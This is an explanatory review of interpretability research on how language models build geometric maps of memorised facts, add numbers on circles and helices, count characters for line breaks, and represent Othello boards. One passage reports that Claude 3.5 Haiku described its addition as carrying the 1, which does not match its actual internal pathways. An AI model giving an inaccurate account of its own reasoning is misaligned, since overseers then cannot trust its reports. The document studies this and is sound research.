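Take four nodes in a line, A–B–C–D, and a training set that contains only the pairs AB, BC and CD. In the lookup table, A scores 1 with B and 0 with both C and D, so nothing indicates that D is further from A than C is. A map of the line comes from the graph Laplacian, a matrix with each node's number of neighbours on the diagonal and −1 for each edge:

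| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, 0, gives every node the same value, so it carries no information about their order. The second one, called the Fiedler vector, has an eigenvalue of about 0.59 and places the nodes at about 0.65, 0.27, −0.27 and −0.65. (As a check, the first row gives 0.65 − 0.27 = 0.38, which is about 0.59 × 0.65.) These values show the order of the whole line, even though its two ends never occur together.

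The ordering appears because this eigenvector keeps neighbours as close as possible. Among all lists of four numbers that sum to zero and whose squares sum to one, it has the smallest total squared difference across the three edges, 0.59. Swapping the positions of B and C would raise the total to 2.

With these positions as one-dimensional embeddings, A's dot product is 0.18 with B, −0.18 with C and −0.43 with D, so it falls with distance. However, A's largest dot product is with itself, and a network that has to predict neighbours must suppress this self-match.

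### Finding a path through memorised edges

The path-finding puzzle described earlier uses a path-star graph, in which many separate paths lead out from a central node. Given the last node of one path (its leaf), the model must write the whole path, starting from the centre. The first step is again the hard one. If the model stored the edges as a lookup table, it would have to trace them back from the leaf to the centre before writing anything.

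Noroozizadeh and colleagues fixed one such graph and trained a 12-layer transformer on it. Some training examples were single edges, which together covered the whole graph in both directions. Others gave a leaf and its full path, but only for 75% of the leaves. The graphs had up to 50,000 nodes and 10,000 paths, with paths of up to 10 hops. The model predicted the first node with up to 100% accuracy for leaves whose paths it had never seen, while guessing among 10,000 paths would succeed 0.01% of the time. It still succeeded when the researchers trained it on the first node alone, with no supervision of the later steps. Mamba, an architecture without attention, also learned the task.

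The embedding of a leaf lies closer to that of the first node on its own path than to those of the first nodes on other paths, including for unseen paths. This suggests that the model can find the first node by comparing the leaf with the centre's neighbours and picking the most similar one, which takes one step however long the path is.

The researchers also froze the embeddings at their random starting values, and the transformer failed to learn the task even after 50,000 passes through the data. This causal evidence is better than a probe could give, but it shows only that the network needs trainable embeddings to learn the task. It does not establish that the trained network makes this particular comparison.

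The path-star graph is also unusually favourable because it has only one real decision. In a harder version, every node on the way out from the centre branches again. The transformer still beat chance, but the task was much harder when the test paths shared no branches with the training paths.

### Why the same task fails in a prompt

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, originally designed the task to make next-token prediction fail. In their version, each example is a new graph with random labels, and the prompt lists its edges in shuffled order. On graphs with d paths, the models chose the right first node about one time in d, even after fitting 200,000 training examples perfectly. This happened with both Mamba and transformers, including a pretrained GPT-2.

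The models learn to copy every step after the first from the list of edges, which they can do because training always shows them the correct earlier tokens. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer. They tested for it by supplying a random first node, and the models almost always followed the path from that node to the wrong end.

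Once the model has learned the shortcut, it predicts the later tokens with almost no error, so they no longer train it to trace the path back from the goal. Only the error on the first token can train it to do this, and predicting that token takes several lookups in a row. One wrong lookup makes the answer wrong, so a network that has learned four of the five lookups does no better than one that has learned none. With 10 candidate operations for each of five steps, only one of the 100,000 combinations lowers the loss. Training succeeds easily when the model has to write the path backwards from the goal, because each step is then a single lookup.

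*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) reproduced the failure with as few as two paths of five nodes and two million training examples. But when the prompt kept each path's edges together and put the question before the graph, all 11 training runs succeeded for every number of paths from two to five. So the difficulty comes partly from the shuffled edges, not only from next-token training.

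Changing the training objective can also help. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) compared several objectives on graphs with five paths of length five. Only the model also trained to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they appear reached perfect accuracy.

In one version the model learns the graph during training, and in the other it receives the graph in a single prompt. A map takes many training steps to form, and the model does no training on a graph that appears only in a prompt. The success with memorised edges is therefore evidence that a model can draw new conclusions from familiar facts, which is a form of recombination, but it doesn't explain how a model could work through a structure it reads for the first time.

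### Explanations that do not work

Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested four reasons why training might favour a map and rejected all of them. They tested mostly on tiny graphs, such as a ring of 15 nodes and a four-by-four grid.

The geometry also appeared in models trained only on single edges, so path-finding examples do not seem to be needed to make a model organise its facts. When the researchers then trained such a model on the first-node task, it reached high accuracy on unseen paths, although its performance deteriorated soon afterwards.

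Limited capacity does not seem to explain why the networks form a map instead of a lookup table. With the embeddings frozen, the same tiny networks memorised every edge in their one remaining layer. A map also formed in a network with 512 dimensions for only 15 nodes, and without any penalty on large parameters. For the large graphs, the researchers estimate that a layer of width d can store about d² associations, or roughly 160,000 in their model, while the graphs have about 50,000 edges. This estimate may be too high, because according to *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026), p associations put a load of p log p / d² on a single lookup matrix, which lowers the limit by a logarithmic factor. But the transformer has 12 layers, each with several matrices.

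A lookup table also does not seem harder for gradient descent to find than the map. It formed in 2 steps in a wide network, while the map took about 100, or about 200 in some runs. Part of this gap may come from the learning rate, because the two-step result used a rate of 0.1, and the map did not form at that rate in the corresponding runs.

The last candidate explanation is that a map describes the data in fewer bits than a lookup table, but for the ring of 15 nodes it takes more. To record which node follows each one, a lookup table needs log₂ 15, or about 3.9, bits per node, and 59 bits in total. A map places the nodes on a circle using two coordinates per node, at about 2.9 bits each, or 87 bits in total. Storing both directions of every edge would double the lookup table to 117 bits and make the map shorter, but on small graphs the map also appears when training includes only one direction.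 Noroozizadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the map might still be simpler by a subtler measure of complexity.

The remaining question, which they call the memorisation puzzle, is why training produces a map even when a lookup table would fit, is faster to find and is about as short. With larger random starting embeddings and a low learning rate, however, the same network stored the ring as a pure lookup table. Raising the learning rate produced a map again, as did strong weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters. So the training settings can determine whether a network learns a map or a lookup table, and an explanation based on the data alone would be incomplete.

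### Spectral bias in a simpler model

To study the map without competition from a lookup table, Noroozizadeh and colleagues reduced the network to its embeddings. The model, a simple version of a graph-embedding method called Node2Vec, applies the softmax rule directly to the dot products between nodes. If V is the table of embeddings and η is the learning rate, each training step changes V by ηCV, where

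C = (D⁻¹A − P) + (D⁻¹A − P)ᵀ.

D⁻¹A contains the true probabilities of each next node and P contains the model's predictions, so C is the prediction error plus its transpose.

On the ring, large random embeddings are nearly perpendicular, so at the start each node scores highest with itself, P is close to the identity matrix and C is close to minus the Laplacian. The Laplacian's eigenvectors are waves around the ring, like those that put the months on a circle. Each training step shrinks every wave in proportion to its eigenvalue. For 15 nodes, the eigenvalue is 0.17 for the waves that vary most slowly around the ring and 3.96 for those that vary most quickly, so the latter shrink about 23 times as fast at first.

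As the faster waves disappear, the embeddings of neighbouring nodes become more alike, and the model assigns a lower probability to each node following itself. This makes the remaining waves shrink less and less, and the slowest waves stop shrinking first. Only one cosine and one sine remain, and they place the nodes on a circle. Researchers call this preference for a few leading eigenvectors a spectral bias. Because those eigenvectors vary slowly across the graph, they contain information about nodes many hops apart.

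Earlier theories of such embeddings usually assumed some outside pressure, such as too few dimensions or a penalty on large parameters. Here the bias appeared with no penalty and with 100 dimensions, far more than the number of nodes. The argument is incomplete because it assumes that the eigenvectors stay the same throughout training, which the researchers observed on small graphs but have not proved.

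A larger gap is that the simple model cannot represent an ordinary lookup table, so it cannot explain why a transformer would learn a map when it could learn either. The maps in transformers are also visibly less regular than the simple model's. Noroozizadeh and colleagues conjecture that transformers have the same bias towards maps but mix in some associative memory. Nobody has yet worked out how training determines the balance between the two.

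### Facts with several relations

A map that puts Marie Curie close to both Warsaw and Paris does not show which city she was born in, because nearness does not specify how two things are related. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) studies facts with a subject, a relation and an answer, such as a person, "birthplace" and a city. The paper uses randomly generated facts, which have no overall pattern for a map to capture.

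Even so, their one-layer transformers stored the facts in the embeddings. Each subject's embedding was approximately a sum of vectors, one for each of its answers, and the feed-forward step selected the answer for the relation being queried. The researchers prove that for N subjects and R relations, an embedding dimension proportional to R log N is enough to store the facts. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, networks with trainable embeddings memorised every fact at 128 dimensions, while those with frozen random embeddings needed 512.

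In their most informative experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues froze a trained network, invented a new set of facts, and calculated subject embeddings that encoded them in the same format as the original facts. The network answered questions about the new facts with substantial accuracy, without retraining. Its feed-forward step had therefore learned a general operation for selecting an answer, which is a small example of the same computation working on new content (link 5).

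Answering a question that chains several facts together in a single pass takes a larger model than looking up one fact. Questions with k steps, such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?", can have Rᵏ different answers for one subject. For 16 relations and three steps, that is 4,096. Ravfogel and colleagues give two designs that answer in a single pass. One has k layers, each wide enough to look up any of the NR facts. The other stores every possible answer in the subject's embedding, which requires about Rᵏ log N dimensions. They also prove that no design can do much better in general. If the model writes down each intermediate answer, it only has to answer one-step questions, so it needs neither the k wide layers nor the larger embeddings.

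The path-star graph avoids this problem because its nodes fall into separate paths, and the first step depends only on which path the leaf belongs to. A map can shorten inference when the facts have a simple overall arrangement like this, but random facts with many relations have no such arrangement.

Large pretrained models show signs of storing facts in the same way. Ravfogel and colleagues fitted linear probes that predict an answer from a model's representation of the subject. On Wikipedia facts that the models had learned, the top prediction was correct 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. The probes worked best in the middle and later layers. This evidence is only correlational, unlike the evidence from the swapped facts in the small network.

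### Two-hop inference and grokking

The shortest chain has two hops. For example, a model might know who wrote a book and who the author's mother is, and have to name the mother without writing down the author's name. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) trained transformers from scratch on a mixture of single facts and two-hop conclusions. The transformers answered new two-hop questions reliably only after training far beyond the point where they fitted the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

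Noroozizadeh and colleagues interpret this delay as a network first storing its facts in a lookup table and later arranging them into a map. This is consistent with the order in their tiny networks, where a lookup table also forms first. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) instead found that, on familiar kinds of data, a network uses the same reasoning path before and after grokking, and that the extra training connects more of the memorised facts to that path. Both accounts could be true, but the second does not require a map.

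After grokking, the transformers in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* could compare facts outside the training distribution but could not chain them. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) narrows the problem to the second hop. Models succeed when the second fact follows patterns they saw in that position during training. Otherwise they fail, even if they can recall that fact by itself.

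A likely reason is that a transformer retrieves single facts in its early layers. In a two-hop question, it needs the first fact before it can retrieve the second, and by then the computation has reached later layers, where the second fact may be unavailable. Looped transformers run the same layers repeatedly, so they can use the same copy of a fact in either hop. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* reports that a looped design generalises robustly when its representations match from layer to layer.

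*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) offers a simpler remedy. It adds training examples in which the intermediate item is both the input and the answer, so the author's name is paired with itself. This teaches the network to treat the item it produces after the first hop as the one it needs for the second.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues suggest a geometric reason for this effect. Some networks place neighbours far apart and nodes two hops apart close together, which helps stop a node from predicting itself. When the training data includes edges from each node to itself, this arrangement no longer has that benefit, and the map becomes smoother.

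### From graphs to text

All the successful path-finding experiments use small models trained from scratch on symbols, with one token per node. In real text, names often span several tokens, and the same fact appears in many wordings.

The large path-star task also required training on every edge in both directions. A transformer trained only on outward edges struggled to write paths in either direction, and one trained only on inward edges failed to write them outward from the centre. This resembles the reversal curse, in which a language model that has learned "A is B" often cannot name A when given B. Text often states a fact in only one direction. Models formed maps of the small graphs without reversed edges, so it is unclear whether they need those edges on large graphs to build the map or only to retrieve facts from it.

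Real text may also contain too few examples of facts being combined. *Grokking in the Wild* (2025) reports that a model never groks a relation unless the training data includes enough multi-hop conclusions per single fact. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) cites work in which the training data needed grew exponentially with the number of hops. The paper also points out that researchers have usually not controlled for facts that occur together in the pretraining text, so a correct answer to a two-hop question may not involve inference.

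Language models often fail to combine two facts that they can recall separately, but they do not have this problem when the facts are in the prompt. The path-star results show the opposite pattern, in which models succeed with memorised facts and fail with facts in the prompt. The map alone therefore cannot explain reasoning in language models, because they can also chain facts that they have only just read.

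## How transformer layers compute with geometric representations

To draw a conclusion from facts, whether memorised or just read, a model must operate on its representations of them. Link 4 of the geometry argument is the claim that a transformer's layers do this geometrically, for example by rotating one set of vectors until it lines up with another. Researchers have good evidence of such operations when models add numbers or count characters, but much weaker evidence of them in tasks that resemble working through an argument.

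### Addition on a clock face

Each hour on a clock face spans 30°, so nine o'clock is at 270°, and adding five hours turns the hand another 150°. The total of 420° is one full turn plus 60°, which is two o'clock. This is addition modulo 12, in which 9 + 5 = 2.

A network can represent the hour n by the pair (cos 30n°, sin 30n°). This makes 9 the vector (0, −1) and 5 the vector (−0.87, 0.5). Two trigonometric identities then give the vector for the sum from products of these coordinates:

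cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

The vector (0.5, 0.87) lies at 60°, so the answer is two o'clock. To produce an output, the network can take the dot product of this vector with the vector for every hour. This gives a score of 1 for two o'clock and 0.87 for its neighbours, one and three o'clock. A second circle, on which each hour advances the angle by 150°, widens the margin because the neighbours score −0.87 there. Summed over both circles, the right answer scores 2 and its closest rivals, twelve and four o'clock, score 1.

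A layer that only takes weighted sums cannot multiply one number's coordinates by the other's, so the nonlinear parts of the network have to do it. Neurons that squared their inputs would be enough, since (x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, credit Liu and colleagues (2022) with discovering that one-layer transformers trained on modular addition generalise when they learn circular representations of the numbers. Nanda and colleagues (2023) then proposed that these networks compute the sum by adding angles, a method now known as the Clock algorithm.

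Zhong and colleagues (2023) found that some of the transformers use a different method, the Pizza algorithm, which works with half the sum of the two angles. Adding the vectors for 9 and 5 gives (−0.87, −0.5), which lies at 210°, half of 420°. The feed-forward step then has to double the angle. Both methods use the same circle and give the same answer, so finding the circle in a network is not enough to tell which method it uses.

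### Reading, changing and reverse-engineering

Probes provide the weakest of three levels of evidence for a computation inside a network, because the network may not use the information a probe detects.

If researchers replace the vector for 9 with the vector for 10 and the model's answer changes from 2 to 3, the intervention gives causal evidence that the vector affects the answer. They still might not know how the layers combine the two numbers, or even what a vector means. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Xeno-Interpretability* that researchers could locate and manipulate a representation that matches no human concept.

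Fully reverse-engineering a network means identifying what every relevant component computes, well enough to predict the network's outputs and mistakes. The work on the Clock algorithm comes close, but according to Kantamneni and Tegmark, Nanda and colleagues could not isolate the trigonometric step in the network.

### Addition on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for the Clock algorithm in three general-purpose language models. The task was to add two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J solved 80.5% of the 10,000 problems, Pythia-6.9B solved 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B solved 98.0%.

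*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* describes the vector for a number with nine quantities: the number itself, and a cosine and a sine for each of four circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The paper calls this shape a generalised helix because a circle combined with a straight direction makes a helix.

A model can compute 36 + 59 by adding the two numbers' angles on each circle. On the circle that repeats every 10, each number advances the angle by 36°, so 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. After subtracting a full turn, their sum is 180°, the position of every number ending in 5. On the circle that repeats every 100, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, and their sum, 342°, is the position of 95. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on this second circle, so a little noise could turn 95 into 94. The first circle separates those two but cannot distinguish 95 from 85, so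 the model needs both. The straight direction distinguishes 95 from 195.

To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers gave them a problem with the wrong first number, then replaced the vector for that number with the helix approximation of the correct number. In GPT-J, this raised the correct answer's score by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real vector. An approximation of the same size from principal component analysis raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial approximation by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect.

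The researchers then traced the computation through GPT-J's 28 layers. An attention step has several heads, each of which looks up earlier positions in its own way. A few heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of both numbers to the final position. The feed-forward steps in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later ones convert it into an answer. With only 1% of its neurons working normally, GPT-J still solved 80% of the problems.

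This is causal evidence for a representation of each number and of their sum. The account of the computation is still incomplete, because Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the feed-forward steps use the trigonometric identities but could not find them doing so. The helix for the sum had less influence in Llama, the most accurate of the three models. In other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than the statistical summary, so it probably misses some of the structure in the number vectors.

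### Rules of thumb

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) reached a different conclusion about some of the same models. It studied the four basic arithmetic operations in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers were enough to produce the answers, and most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers.

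When a model computes 226 − 68, one neuron activates because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to different patterns, such as an even first number. No single neuron identifies 158, but together they make it the most probable answer. Researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to rules of this kind and called the mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

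This evidence is also causal, because switching off the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. In Pythia, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy to almost zero at every stage of training the researchers examined, from step 23,000 to step 143,000, so they found no sign that a different mechanism came first. On average, more rules applied to the problems Llama3-8B got wrong than to those it got right, but together those rules gave the correct answer slightly less support.

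The two accounts overlap more than they seem to. A neuron that responds whenever a sum ends in 5 follows a rule of thumb, but it also detects a position on the circle that repeats every 10. The accounts differ on whether the model first builds a representation of the sum or many neurons support the answer directly. The method may vary between models. Kantamneni and Tegmark analysed GPT-J in detail, while Nikankin and colleagues concentrated on a Llama model, and the helix for the sum mattered less in the Llama family. Both studies used only numbers that fit in a single token, so neither tested longer sums, which could show whether a model uses a general procedure or a set of narrow rules.

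Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, appears to add numbers by combining rough estimates with exact rules. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) found that it computes 36 + 59 along parallel pathways. One estimates that the sum is near 92. Another uses a memorised table of one-digit sums, in which numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. The estimate and the final digit together give 95. When the researchers asked the model for its method, its explanation was the standard one of carrying the 1, which does not match these pathways.

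Such a narrow rule can be useful in many settings. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is also active when the model predicts the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volume number plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. This is a small case of recombination, since the model uses the same arithmetic in sums and in citations. The researchers could not explain how the model recognises that it needs to add to predict the year.

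### Rotating a count to find the end of a line

Many training documents have lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict a line break, a model has to compare the space left on the line with the length of the next word, but tokens aren't labelled with their length in characters. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

The average vectors for counts of 1 to 150 characters since the last line break form a twisted curve, and six dimensions are needed to account for 95% of their variation. A linear probe still predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, even though the vectors don't lie along a single direction. A curve can keep 150 counts clearly apart while the vectors stay similar in length, whereas a straight line would have to be extremely long.

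The curve also lets the model compare the count with the line width. Suppose, as a simplification, that both lie on a circle, with 2° for each character. If a line has room for 50 characters and 42 are used, the count is at 84° and the width at 100°. A layer that rotates every count by 16° lines up the two vectors, so their dot product peaks when exactly eight characters remain. The same rotation works for any width. If the count and the width were single numbers, their product would keep growing with the count, with no peak to mark the end of the line.

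Some of Claude's attention heads perform this kind of rotation. The cosine between matching count and width vectors is at most about 0.25 before the rotation, but afterwards it is close to 1 for widths slightly larger than the count. One head alone would not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads with different offsets. Near the end of the network, the model represents the space left and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't.

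The researchers confirmed parts of this account by intervening on the model. Replacing the representation of the current count with that of a different count changed whether the model broke the line. Removing the six-dimensional subspace had a large effect on the loss only where the next token was a line break.

They also used the mechanism to find text that makes the model predict badly. Some of the counting heads respond to "@@", which marks positions in listings of changes to computer code. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose interfered with these heads and disrupted line-break prediction. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

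This comes closer to full reverse-engineering than the work on the helix, because the researchers identified the rotation in the model's parameters. They did not establish how the model infers the width from several earlier lines or handles words of more than one token. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (Sinii and Balagansky, 2026) looked for the same representation in Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia models, and found that a model's size alone does not determine how well it predicts line breaks.

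Curved representations seem to control outputs in other tasks too. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) found that the distance between two points along such a curve matches the distance between the output distributions they produce. The paper did not study why training creates this match.

### Intermediate facts

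Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this through a memorised link between the two cities or by first identifying the state as Texas. To test this, Lindsey and colleagues built a replacement model that approximates Claude's neurons with 30 million features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. In this model, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to support "Austin". The model also used a shortcut that bypassed Texas.

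The researchers then intervened in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features they had found using a similar question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". In a medical example, a list of symptoms activated features for pre-eclampsia, a pregnancy complication that the prompt did not name. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested asking about appetite instead of visual disturbances.

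These experiments give causal evidence that the model uses an intermediate conclusion that it never writes down. But they show little about how common this is, because the method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and the published examples are successes. They also support only a weak form of link 4, because the features are directions but the result does not depend on the model placing Texas at a particular distance from California. The line-breaking mechanism, in contrast, works only because of the shape of the curve.

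### Reasoning as a path

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Reasoning*, treat a whole argument as a path with one point for each step. To find a point, they give the model the argument up to and including that step and average the final-layer vectors of the step's tokens. The velocity is the difference between one point and the next. The curvature at three successive points is one divided by the radius of the circle through them.

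Velocity and curvature can separate an argument's form from its subject. The path through (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) is far from the path through (5, 5), (6, 5) and (6, 6), but the two have identical velocities and curvatures. If an argument's subject determines where its path lies and its logic determines the steps along it, two arguments with the same form but different subjects should have paths with similar velocities and curvatures.

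To vary form and subject separately, the researchers had GPT-5 write 30 logical templates of 8 to 16 steps and rewrite them for 20 topics in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. They then compared the paths in five Qwen models and one Llama model, with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. These are the average similarities for Qwen3 0.6B, measured by cosine for position and velocity and by correlation for curvature:

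| | Same logic | Same topic | Same language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Velocity | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Curvature | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Velocity, steps shuffled | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Curvature, steps shuffled | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Position depends mostly on language and a little more on topic than on logic. Velocity and curvature depend more on logic, though the velocity similarity is only 0.17. The other models showed the same pattern.

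However, arguments written from one template share their logic, put conditionals, assertions and conclusions in the same order, and probably word them in similar ways. The movements could therefore reflect the type of each sentence rather than whether one statement follows from another. Shuffling the steps disrupts both the logic and the order of sentence types, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations. A better control would alter a premise so that the conclusion no longer followed, but keep the form of every sentence.

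The evidence is also purely correlational. Zhou and colleagues measured how models represent arguments given as input. They did not change a path to see whether the model's conclusion changed, and they acknowledge that they cannot relate their measures to the accuracy of a model's answers. The results show that the representations contain some information about an argument's form, which is the weakest of the three levels. Zhou and colleagues suggest that next-token training alone can produce this geometry, but they also say that standard further training may contribute.

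In a later paper, *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) used interventions to study the narrower problem of how a model finds the right fact in its prompt. Zhou gave models lists such as "Alice eats an apple. Bob eats a pear." and measured how the vector at the final position changed when the question switched from Alice to Bob. Averaging this change over many lists gives a vector that means roughly "go from the first fact to the second".

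Zhou then added such vectors to questions about new lists of four facts, with different names and contents. Qwen2.5-7B answered with the intended fact in 84.1% of cases, Gemma-3-4B in 53.9% and Llama-3.1-8B in 36.2%. Random vectors of the same length produced the intended fact in at most 0.01% of cases. The vector therefore selects a position in the list, and the model answers with whichever fact is there.

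A model needs an operation that works regardless of the facts' content to reason from premises it has never seen. In OLMo-2-7B, this arrangement appeared early in pretraining, within the first 42 billion tokens, so next-token training is enough to produce it. But the operation retrieves only one fact, and Zhou's experiments do not explain how a model combines two. The much lower success rate in Llama suggests that a single shared vector describes some models better than others.

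### Predicting without a separate map

A model could also predict well without first building a clean map and then computing on it. The 2026 study *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* examines this in a setting where the researchers could calculate the ideal predictions exactly. A walker on a square grid moves left, right, up or down, and must end at a fixed point after 20 moves. All routes that do so are equally likely. A network reads the first few moves and predicts the next one.

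Suppose the walker must finish where it started and its first four moves were all to the right. Its next move is left with probability 25/64, up or down with probability 15/64 each, and right with probability 9/64. These probabilities depend only on where the walker is and how many moves remain, so the order of the earlier moves doesn't matter.

The transformers in the study extract this information in their first attention step. This step gives the earlier moves almost equal weight in an average, and opposite moves contribute opposite vectors. After three moves right and one left, in any order, the average is half a square to the right per move. A separate part of the vector records the time. Later layers use position and time to compute probabilities for the next move.

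Networks trained with different endpoints had almost the same representation after the first attention step, with similarity scores of 0.95 to 0.97 out of 1 for those that trained well. Their representations diverged in the next step, where each network has to make its own predictions. In a version with obstacles, the transformers also distinguished positions that have the same next-move probabilities but different futures, as a belief state would.

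The researchers worked out the first stage from the attention pattern and the vectors that each move contributes, so they came close to fully reverse-engineering it. For the later layers, they describe how the arrangement of points bends but do not identify the computation that bends it.

They also trained 60 recurrent networks on the same walks. These reached the same ideal loss, and probes could read position and time from them, but the networks mixed this information with other variation and had no separate stage for it. Next-token training therefore does not require a network to separate a map from the computations on it. The transformers separated the two because attention makes it easy to average the moves.

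A separate map might still help with unfamiliar problems, since a network could keep the map and change only the later computation. The study did not test its networks on longer walks or other conditions outside their training distribution, so it is unknown whether the transformers would have handled them better than the recurrent networks.

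## Whether good prediction means learning the underlying rules

Link 5 of the geometry argument requires the model's rules to work on unfamiliar problems. A model can predict accurately, track what produced its text, arrange that information neatly and compute with it, and still fail on such problems. The clearest tests come from domains whose rules researchers know completely, such as board games, street maps and planetary orbits.

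### The board inside OthelloGPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, OthelloGPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training text gave only the square of each move, with no board, colours or rules. In new games, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

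Memorised games cannot explain this. Every game begins with one of four moves. The researchers picked one of the four and trained another model without any of the games that begin with it, about a quarter of all possible games. The model's error rate was still only 0.02%.

A nonlinear probe read the contents of the squares from the best layer with 1.7% error, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. The researchers then adjusted the model's internal vectors until the probe gave a different reading for a chosen square. If the model uses the board that the probe reads, its predictions should change to the moves that are legal on the altered board. In 1,000 ordinary positions, the model made an average of 0.12 errors (illegal moves included or legal moves missed) after the change, compared with 2.68 if its predictions had stayed the same. In another 1,000 positions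 that no legal game can reach, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59.

The unreachable positions are the best evidence here for link 5. No training game could have contained them, so the model must have applied its procedure for finding legal moves to boards it never had to represent in training.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes the worry that a nonlinear probe, which can do some computing of its own, worked out the board itself instead of reading it from the model. The linear probes described earlier, which label discs by player instead of by colour, largely removed this worry, and *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that they work even on a one-layer model. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) recounts that adding simple vectors in this encoding also changes the predicted moves. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*,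 Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they learned similar board features.

Even a linear probe's score can be misleading, because some of the board is easy to guess from the list of moves. Pranjal Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each score with a floor, which is what simple summaries of the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is the best prediction possible from the whole input. The useful number is the share of the gap that the probe recovers:

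(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A score of 0.6 recovers 83% of the gap between floor and ceiling if the floor is 0.1 and the ceiling is 0.7, but only 25% if they are 0.5 and 0.9. Garg rechecked four well-known probing studies by comparing their scores with a floor and ceiling, and found that the input text largely explained some of their results. The Othello result held up, most strongly when the probe labelled discs by player.

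### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Checking whether a model's moves are legal can be a weak test of whether it has learned the rules. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four that continues until the board is full. Players drop discs into seven columns, and a move is illegal only if the column is full. With 1,000 rows, a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time.

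The researchers' main test used 4,580 intersections in Manhattan, joined by 9,846 one-way connections. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "N, NW, E". One transformer learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes on maps with altered distances, and one from random walks. For start and destination pairs that were not in the training data, all three gave valid routes at least 96% of the time. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

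To test how well the models had learned the map, Vafa and colleagues used a result from formal language theory. Two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination must allow exactly the same continuations, while routes that reach different intersections must differ in some continuation, though perhaps only after many turns. The compression score measures how well a model meets the first requirement, and the distinction scores measure the second. The model trained on random walks scored at least 0.99 on distinction but only 0.50 on compression. The other two models did poorly on both.

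Vafa and colleagues also built a map from the random-walk model's routes. Their algorithm added a false street only when a route could not fit the real ones. The resulting map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. For comparison, they added random mistakes to correct routes at the model's error rate. The map built from those routes was much closer to the real one, so random mistakes alone do not explain the errors in the model's map.

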